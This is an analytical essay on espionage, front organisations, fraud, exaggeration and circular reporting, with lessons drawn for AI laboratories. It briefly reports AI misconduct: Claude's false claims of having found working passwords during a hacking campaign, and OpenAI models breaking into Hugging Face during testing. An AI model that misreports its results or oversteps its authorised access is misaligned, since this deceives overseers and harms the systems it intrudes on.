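**Travel and contact reporting.** Americans with security clearances must report most foreign travel and certain contacts with foreigners. One report of a friendly consultant means little, but several reports of the same consultant may reveal an operation. Mallory was caught partly because he told the CIA about his Chinese contacts, apparently to cover himself. Investigators then found incriminating messages on a phone the contacts had given him. Most staff at AI companies have no clearance, so the government's rule doesn't cover them and a company has to write its own. Such a rule takes time to follow and means giving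 up some privacy, and a determined thief will conceal what he is doing, as Ding did when he hid his second job from Google for more than a year.

**Vetting.** Background checks can find debts, false qualifications and undeclared foreign ties before someone gets access. They are much worse at predicting what a person will do later. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while he was spying for Moscow. Checks also stop when people leave, though former staff still remember what they learned. About 212,000 workers had left the federal government by late January 2026, including about 61,000 from the Pentagon. Vetting is also slow. A Top Secret clearance can take a year.

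An organisation can **separate access**, so that each employee sees only what the job requires, and watch for large transfers of files. This works without guessing who is disloyal, and it limits what a hacker can take with a stolen password. Ding's files covered several layers of Google's system, from chips to the software that coordinates them, so narrower access would probably have left him with less. That is an inference from one case, and no company has published a test of the method. Separating access makes research harder, because engineers often solve problems by looking at work outside their own. AI companies could start by restricting their most valuable files, such as finished models and the recipes for training them, and leave ordinary code more open.

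Public warnings take little effort but seem to achieve less. Smiao's website went offline while Reuters was examining Lesser's findings, yet Lesser later found far more sites than he had exposed. His think tank wants LinkedIn to verify companies that recruit people with clearances. It also suggests that the government use fake profiles to bait recruiters, and it cites a proposal to let targets keep a spy's money in return for feeding him false information. Verification is the easiest of these to defend. It would inconvenience some honest small firms, but a Singapore consultancy with a website copied from a roofer's would struggle to pass.

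### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft for China. Prosecutors soon also used it against academics who had allegedly failed to tell American funding agencies about Chinese jobs or grants. Failing to disclose these ties can be serious, but it isn't spying, and several of these cases collapsed.

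Gang Chen was head of mechanical engineering at MIT when Golden asked him about the Iranian engineer there. In January 2021 FBI agents arrested Chen on charges of hiding Chinese ties from the Department of Energy. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after department officials said he had not needed to disclose them. In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after a jury failed to agree. By then Hu had lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest.

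MIT Technology Review built a database of China Initiative cases in late 2021 because the Justice Department had not publicly defined what counted as one. Of the 148 people it found, 130 were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. The rate was low partly because some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's national-security division, ended the initiative in February 2022. He had found no sign that prejudice drove the decisions to prosecute, but he accepted that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful impression of bias.

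The initiative also harmed many scientists who were never charged. Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between late 2021 and early 2022. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought of leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and hostility towards Asians during the pandemic may have affected the answers too. But the researchers also tracked scientists' moves through the addresses on published papers, and found that departures of experienced Chinese-born scientists had risen by about 75% after the initiative began. Many went to China with years of American training, so the initiative probably sent China some of the knowledge it was meant to protect.

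American AI laboratories employ many researchers born in China, so the same mistake would do them serious harm. Birthplace is also a poor guide to who will spy. Yeo was Singaporean, and Ames and Mallory were Americans. Chinese services do sometimes try to recruit people with family in China, because they can threaten the relatives, and an employer that ignored this would leave those employees without help. Such an employee may be the first to receive a suspicious message, but she will hesitate to report it if the last colleague who mentioned a Chinese contact became a suspect.

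## How can either side be deceived?

A false recruiter lies to get information from people, and others use the same channels to pass on false information. A seller can persuade an agency to buy software that doesn't work, and a government can let foreign spies steal plans containing deliberate errors. Researchers may not know that an intelligence agency is paying them, or that the institute they work for is a front.

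### Dennis Montgomery's hidden messages

Dennis Montgomery, a software developer in Nevada, first offered Hollywood a way to colour old films, then offered casinos a way to spot cheats on security tapes. When neither worked out, he turned to Washington, where money for fighting terrorism was plentiful after September 11, 2001. *Montgomery v. Risen* (Pillard, 2017) takes this history from *Pay Any Price*, a book by the journalist James Risen, whom Montgomery sued for defamation.

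Montgomery's company, eTreppid, promised to supply the military with software that could recognise people and objects in video from Predator drones. Special Operations Command and the Air Force gave it almost $10 million in contracts, according to *Dubious Deal, Cloaked by National Security Claim*, a 2011 New York Times story. The CIA was more interested in Montgomery's claim that al-Qaeda was hiding messages in Al Jazeera broadcasts and that his software could find them. A former official told the newspaper that for a few months the agency considered the software its "most important, most sensitive" intelligence tool.

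The software produced strings of letters and numbers. Some had AF, AA or UA followed by a few digits and looked like Air France, American Airlines and United flight numbers. Others looked like map coordinates. In December 2003 the CIA's director, George Tenet, took the results to President Bush, who grounded a series of flights from France, Britain and Mexico. Younge's *CIA blunder on al-Jazeera terror messages* puts the number of cancelled flights at 30. A former senior CIA official told Risen that people at a White House meeting had briefly but seriously discussed shooting down airliners over the Atlantic.

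There were no hidden messages. According to the trial judge's ruling in *Montgomery v. Risen* (Contreras, 2016), Tom Ridge, the homeland security secretary at the time, later confirmed this, but he defended raising the terror alert and said the CIA's analysis was not the only reason for it. Montgomery's software therefore contributed to the disruption but may not account for all of it.

Some of the output should have made analysts suspicious. The supposed targets included Tappahannock, a Virginia town of 2,000 people. Large airlines use so many flight numbers that an invented one has a fair chance of matching a real flight. French flights were among those affected, and French officials demanded to know where the warning came from. A French technology firm then examined the software and concluded that the broadcasts had too few pixels to contain such messages.

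Risen's book also describes how Montgomery may have cheated in a test of his other product. He stood in a field with a toy bazooka while officers indoors watched a screen to see whether the software would recognise it. Warren Trepp, his financial backer, told the FBI that Montgomery had used a hidden phone to signal an employee, who pressed a key to show a picture of a bazooka on the screen. Montgomery denies it and says the Air Force verified his tests. Trepp is not an ideal witness, because he and Montgomery later fought in court over money and the software's code.

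Better evidence comes from Montgomery's refusal to produce the software. In the dispute with Trepp's company, a Nevada court ordered him to hand it over and fined him $2,500 for each day he failed to, but he settled without doing so. In his case against Risen, the FBI offered to help him get the software from its files if he would explain where to look, but he never did. The appeals court upheld the judgment for Risen because Montgomery had offered no evidence from which a jury could conclude that the software worked. It did not rule that he had committed fraud. Montgomery argued that the software was classified, but Pillard doubted this and pointed out that courts have ways to examine secret material.

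The Pentagon kept working with Montgomery after the CIA lost faith in him. Risen thinks this was because CIA officials were reluctant to tell their Pentagon counterparts what had happened. In Daub (2014), *How a Reno casino con man duped the CIA*, Risen says secrecy let Montgomery go from agency to agency for years. The Justice Department also went to court to keep details of the technology secret. Montgomery takes this as proof that his work was important, but a government that had made an embarrassing mistake would also have had reason to keep the details secret.

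### What the CIA fed to Soviet spies

A spy who steals a machine can't ask the manufacturer why it has stopped working. In the early 1980s the CIA took advantage of this with help from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who had volunteered to work for French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell. Vetrov's job was to evaluate the technology that Soviet spies stole from the West. He supplied about 4,000 documents, which named more than 200 KGB officers and listed the items they still had to obtain. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981.

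The best account of what followed is *The Farewell Dossier*, by Gus Weiss, an economist on Reagan's National Security Council staff. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the CIA's director, that the agency itself supply the items on the list, altered to seem genuine on arrival and fail later. He thought the plan would succeed even if the KGB discovered it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything they had stolen.

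By Weiss's account, the Soviets put doctored computer chips in military equipment and installed flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. Faulty plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. The CIA also warned its NATO allies, and about 200 Soviet officers and their sources lost their posts or their cover.

Vetrov's documents and the American decision to exploit them are well established. The damage is less certain, because Weiss was judging the success of his own idea and Soviet factories could have broken down for many other reasons.

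The most famous part of the story has the weakest evidence. In a 2004 memoir, Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary and National Security Council staff member, wrote that the Americans had tampered with software the KGB was trying to steal from a Canadian firm. The software was meant to run pumps and valves on a Siberian gas pipeline. According to Reed, it worked normally for a while, then raised the pressure beyond what the joints could bear, causing the largest non-nuclear explosion ever seen from space.

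*Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) repeated Reed's account on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, but acknowledged that the Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, had found no primary documents to support it. Vasily Pchelintsev, a former KGB chief in the region, called the story rubbish. He agreed that a pipeline had exploded in 1982 but blamed poor construction, according to *Did the CIA blow up a Siberian pipeline in 1982*. A former KGB officer might deny an embarrassing American success. It is harder to explain why Weiss, who proposed the sabotage and was proud of it, mentioned faulty turbines but no explosion. Perhaps that part was still secret when he wrote. An explosion caused by sabotage remains possible, but the evidence is too weak to cite it as fact.

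Anyone who steals AI technology risks being given a flawed copy, as the KGB was with the technology it stole. If a company knew someone was copying its training code, it could plant a version with a few wrong settings, and the thief might waste months of computing time before suspecting anything.

The CIA's reported briefings to American AI companies are open to the same trick. If Chinese counterintelligence discovered how the CIA learns about a Chinese laboratory, it could let the agency overhear a false report that a promising method had failed, in the hope that American engineers would abandon it. Nothing public suggests that this has happened, but the engineers would have trouble detecting it, because they can't question the source and may not know whether the information came from a person or an intercepted message.

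### The Human Ecology Fund

In the 1950s and 1960s the CIA deceived many of the American and foreign academics whose work it supported. In 1955 it helped create the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, later renamed the Human Ecology Fund, which looked like a small private foundation. Its president, Harold Wolff, was a respected neurologist at Cornell University's medical college who had studied Communist interrogation methods for the CIA. Much of the society's money came through MKUltra, the agency's secret research programme on controlling human behaviour.

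John Marks, a former State Department official, pieced together the fund's history in *The Search for the "Manchurian Candidate"* (1979), using CIA files he obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Some grants paid for research that interested the agency. Others, such as one for a study of how circumcision affected Turkish boys, mainly made the fund look respectable. The psychotherapist Carl Rogers took the fund's money and joined its board, and his name would have reassured other applicants.

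Jay Schulman, a left-wing sociologist at Rutgers University, used a grant to study refugees from the Hungarian uprising of 1956, not knowing that the CIA was paying for it. He later said he had been naive not to question where the money came from. That seems too harsh, because if he had checked, he would have found a real office and a famous professor.

The fund also gave roughly $60,000 to Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist at McGill University in Montreal. Cameron used drugs to keep patients asleep for long periods, gave them intensive electric shocks and played them the same recorded messages over and over. They had come to him for treatment and had not agreed to take part in experiments for an intelligence agency. Cameron had begun this work before he received the grant, and he may not have known that the CIA was behind it. By helping to pay for the work in secret, the CIA avoided the questions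 that an open funder would have faced. In 1988 it paid $750,000 to settle a lawsuit by some of his former patients.

Most of the evidence about MKUltra is gone because the CIA's director, Richard Helms, ordered staff to destroy the files in 1973. Some financial records survived because they were stored elsewhere. In 1977 a later director, Stansfield Turner, told senators that the programme had involved 80 institutions, including 44 colleges and universities, and that some of them had not known of the CIA's role.

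Hidden funding does not make a study false, and the refugees presumably told Schulman the same things they would have if he had been on an open government grant. But he had no chance to refuse the money, and his readers could not ask why someone wanted the study. Readers of a think-tank report can at least look for a donor's interests if the donor is listed.

In 1967, after journalists exposed the CIA's secret support for student groups and other organisations, President Johnson accepted a policy against covert funding of American educational and voluntary bodies. The policy did not end all concealment, and the CIA later held conferences without disclosing its role.

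### The Social Research Center

Russian operators have used a similar disguise more recently. The Social Research Center presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Russians appeared to control it through an invented person (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

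Lautman (2026) explains in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that the operators used the name of an invented person, Mia Clark, to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work. The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original. The deception was hard to spot because real people were doing honest work, whereas the fake consultancy Wavemax gave itself away by copying a roofing company's website.

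The centre was part of a wider campaign, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark" in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. Its operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and to write reports for their superiors. In one report, they claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian news outlet did report such an event at a school. A Polish report about it then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring people who professed support for Bandera from entry, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

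OpenAI had unusually good evidence because it could read what the operators typed. But the operators were trying to impress their bosses, and OpenAI found that they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. Their reports are therefore strong evidence of what they were trying to do but weaker evidence of what they achieved. OpenAI also saw possible links to Politology, a network that Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken over, but did not attribute the campaign to any particular group.

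The operators' aim is unclear, since most of the centre's articles were not propaganda. They may have been building a reputation to use later. A research centre also gives its owners an excuse to question experts who would not talk to a Russian official. The published accounts do not link the centre to AI research or defence agencies, but the same method would work there. A small AI policy institute, with real graduates on its staff, could interview laboratory employees for months without arousing suspicion.

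Another false institute, which OpenAI had exposed in August, was much easier to catch. The International Burke Institute claimed to be a community of experts in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of 36 articles in a sample came from elsewhere on the internet. The site credited one on migration to an Australian food scientist. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the site also listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. An email to any of them would have exposed the fraud. The same check would have failed with the Social Research Center, whose staff sincerely believed they worked for a real institution.

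### When a true claim grows too large

Exaggeration starts from something real. A product works, but less well than the seller suggests, or a rival is making progress, but more slowly than an analyst claims. Exaggeration is more common than fraud and harder to punish, because the document often contains a more careful version of the claim that the exaggerator can point to.

Many people in this field gain from exaggeration. A developer that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Officials who believe that China is about to overtake the United States may relax rules for American companies and spend more on their products. An analyst with an alarming finding gets more invitations to brief officials than one who has found little, and an agency can use the same finding to request a larger budget.

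Anthropic's November 2025 report on suspected Chinese state hackers who used Claude is a good test case. The company said the hackers let the model do 80% to 90% of the work and stepped in at only a few important points. Anthropic called the operation the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out with little human involvement.

Critics objected that nobody could check this. Anthropic did not publish the usual technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses and files, so other security teams could not look for them on their own networks. The hackers relied mostly on ordinary, freely available tools, and only a few of the attacks succeeded. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused companies like Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since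 it argued in the same report that the abilities the hackers had exploited made Claude valuable for defence.

There are good replies to much of this. Anthropic volunteered facts that weakened its story, including the low success rate and Claude's repeated claims to have found passwords that did not work. Publishing every trace could have identified victims or taught other attackers, and Anthropic said it had informed the affected organisations and the authorities. LeCun had interests too, because Meta had built much of its AI strategy on open models.

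The general warning became much more credible in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing with no hostile hacker directing them. But that incident does not confirm the report's account of what happened in 2025, including the 80% to 90% figure and the claim that the Chinese state was responsible. An official could sensibly have used the report to prepare for attacks by AI agents, but should not have relied on that figure without seeing the underlying records.

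People can also exaggerate a careful report when they repeat it. In 2026 OpenAI described a group of accounts from China that had used ChatGPT to criticise the building of data centres in the United States. The finding suited OpenAI, which needs those data centres, but the company also said that the operation did not appear to have shifted public opinion. A lobbyist who told Congress that China was behind local opposition to data centres would be going beyond what OpenAI had reported.

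### How one report becomes three

Circular reporting happens when people receive the same claim through several routes and mistake it for several independent confirmations, and it can happen without anyone lying.

Suppose an official hears that a Chinese laboratory has secretly matched the best American model. From experience with similar rumours, she gives it a 5% chance of being true. She then receives three reports supporting the claim, from a think tank, a newspaper and a friendly foreign agency. Each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. For example, the think tank might publish such a report for 60% of true claims like this one and 20% of false ones.

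A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19, or one true rumour of this kind for every 19 false ones. A report that is three times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false multiplies the first number by three. If her three reports are independent, the odds become 27 to 19, which is a 27 in 46 chance, or about 59%, that the claim is true.

Now suppose the newspaper got the claim by interviewing the think tank's author, and the foreign agency got it from the newspaper. Once the think tank had published, the other two reports would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. They add no evidence, so she can multiply by three only once. The odds are 3 to 19, which is a chance of 3 in 22, or about 14%.

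| Reports she has read | Chance if they are independent | Chance if all copy one source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One | 14% | 14% |
| Two | 32% | 14% |
| Three | 59% | 14% |

If she treats copies as confirmations, she will think the claim is probably true when it is probably false. Real cases often fall between the two columns. The newspaper might have made some checks of its own, in which case its article would be some evidence, but weaker than a fully independent report. If the second and third reports were each only 1.5 times as likely to appear if the claim were true as if it were false, the chance that the claim is true would be about 26%.

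The story of the Siberian explosion spread in much this way. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* took it from Reed's memoir. A column in the Taipei Times (2004) presented it as an unremarked triumph of American intelligence, and the National Security Archive's blog retold it nine years later. At least two of these accounts depended on Reed, so together they are weaker evidence than a reader who found all three might think. The columnist had once worked down the hall from Weiss and might have learned something from him, so it would be worth asking the columnist how he knew.

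The case against Montgomery has some of the same weakness. Risen's book relied on earlier articles, including one he had co-written, and several of its most vivid details came from people who had fallen out with Montgomery. But the case does not depend only on these sources. Ridge confirmed that there were no messages, and John Brennan, who in 2003 ran the centre that distributed intelligence on terrorist threats, gave the Senate a similar written answer in 2013. Montgomery's failure to produce the software in two lawsuits is separate evidence.

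### Which checks work, and what secrecy does to them

The best protection against a dishonest seller is a test on data he has not seen. The CIA had no confirmed al-Qaeda message to check Montgomery's answers against. But it could have given him the same recording twice under different labels, with others in between, and run the software on its own computers while he waited outside. Software that could read hidden messages would have produced the same string both times. AI models also need to be tested on unseen data, because a developer may have trained its model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident.

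Secrecy can help with this, as in the NSA's classified benchmark, but it also keeps outsiders from judging whether the test is any good. A developer without clearances can't see the data its product will work on, so testers may have to use harmless substitutes that are easier than the real thing. Results also fail to reach the next buyer, as when the CIA stopped trusting Montgomery but the Pentagon still trusted him. Agencies could fix this problem cheaply by sharing a list of failed products, without revealing what each agency had wanted them for.

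The remedy for circular reporting is to trace a claim to its first source, by asking each author how they know and following the answers back to someone who saw the event or has the document. This is slow but often easy with published work, as the pipeline story shows. It is much harder with secret intelligence, because agencies disguise their sources even from one another. One report may cite "an engineer with good access" and another "a reliable foreign contact", and both may mean the same man. The agencies running the sources could tell analysts whether two reports share a source without naming anybody. Newspaper readers have no such help when several articles cite unnamed officials.

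Disclosing funding works best when people are biased but honest. It would have helped readers of Anthropic's hacking report, who could see that the company sells security tools. It does much less to expose a front organisation. A researcher at the Social Research Center could have truthfully declared that the centre paid her, and the Human Ecology Fund's grantees could have named the fund. To find the real sponsor, someone has to ask where the institution gets its money and check its bank and registration records. Even these records can mislead when an intelligence agency has arranged a false trail, and a government hiding its role will not correct them.

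Reviewers with no stake in the result can catch both fraud and exaggeration, but they are rare in secret work. Most people with the right clearances work for an agency or one of its contractors, and the fewer people who are allowed to know about a project, the more likely it is that all of them helped approve it. The CIA's science directorate had the expertise to examine Montgomery's software, but senior officials there had already vouched for him and would have had to admit a mistake.

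A reviewer who wants the claim to be false may do as well as a neutral one. Montgomery's results had grounded flights from France, so the French government had good reason to look for a flaw, and the firm it chose found one. An agency could get the same benefit by appointing a small cleared team from another department and judging it by the errors it finds. The team would need the authority to see the product itself, not only the seller's demonstration. By Risen's account, the CIA revealed its source to the French only when they forced it to, after the flights had stopped.
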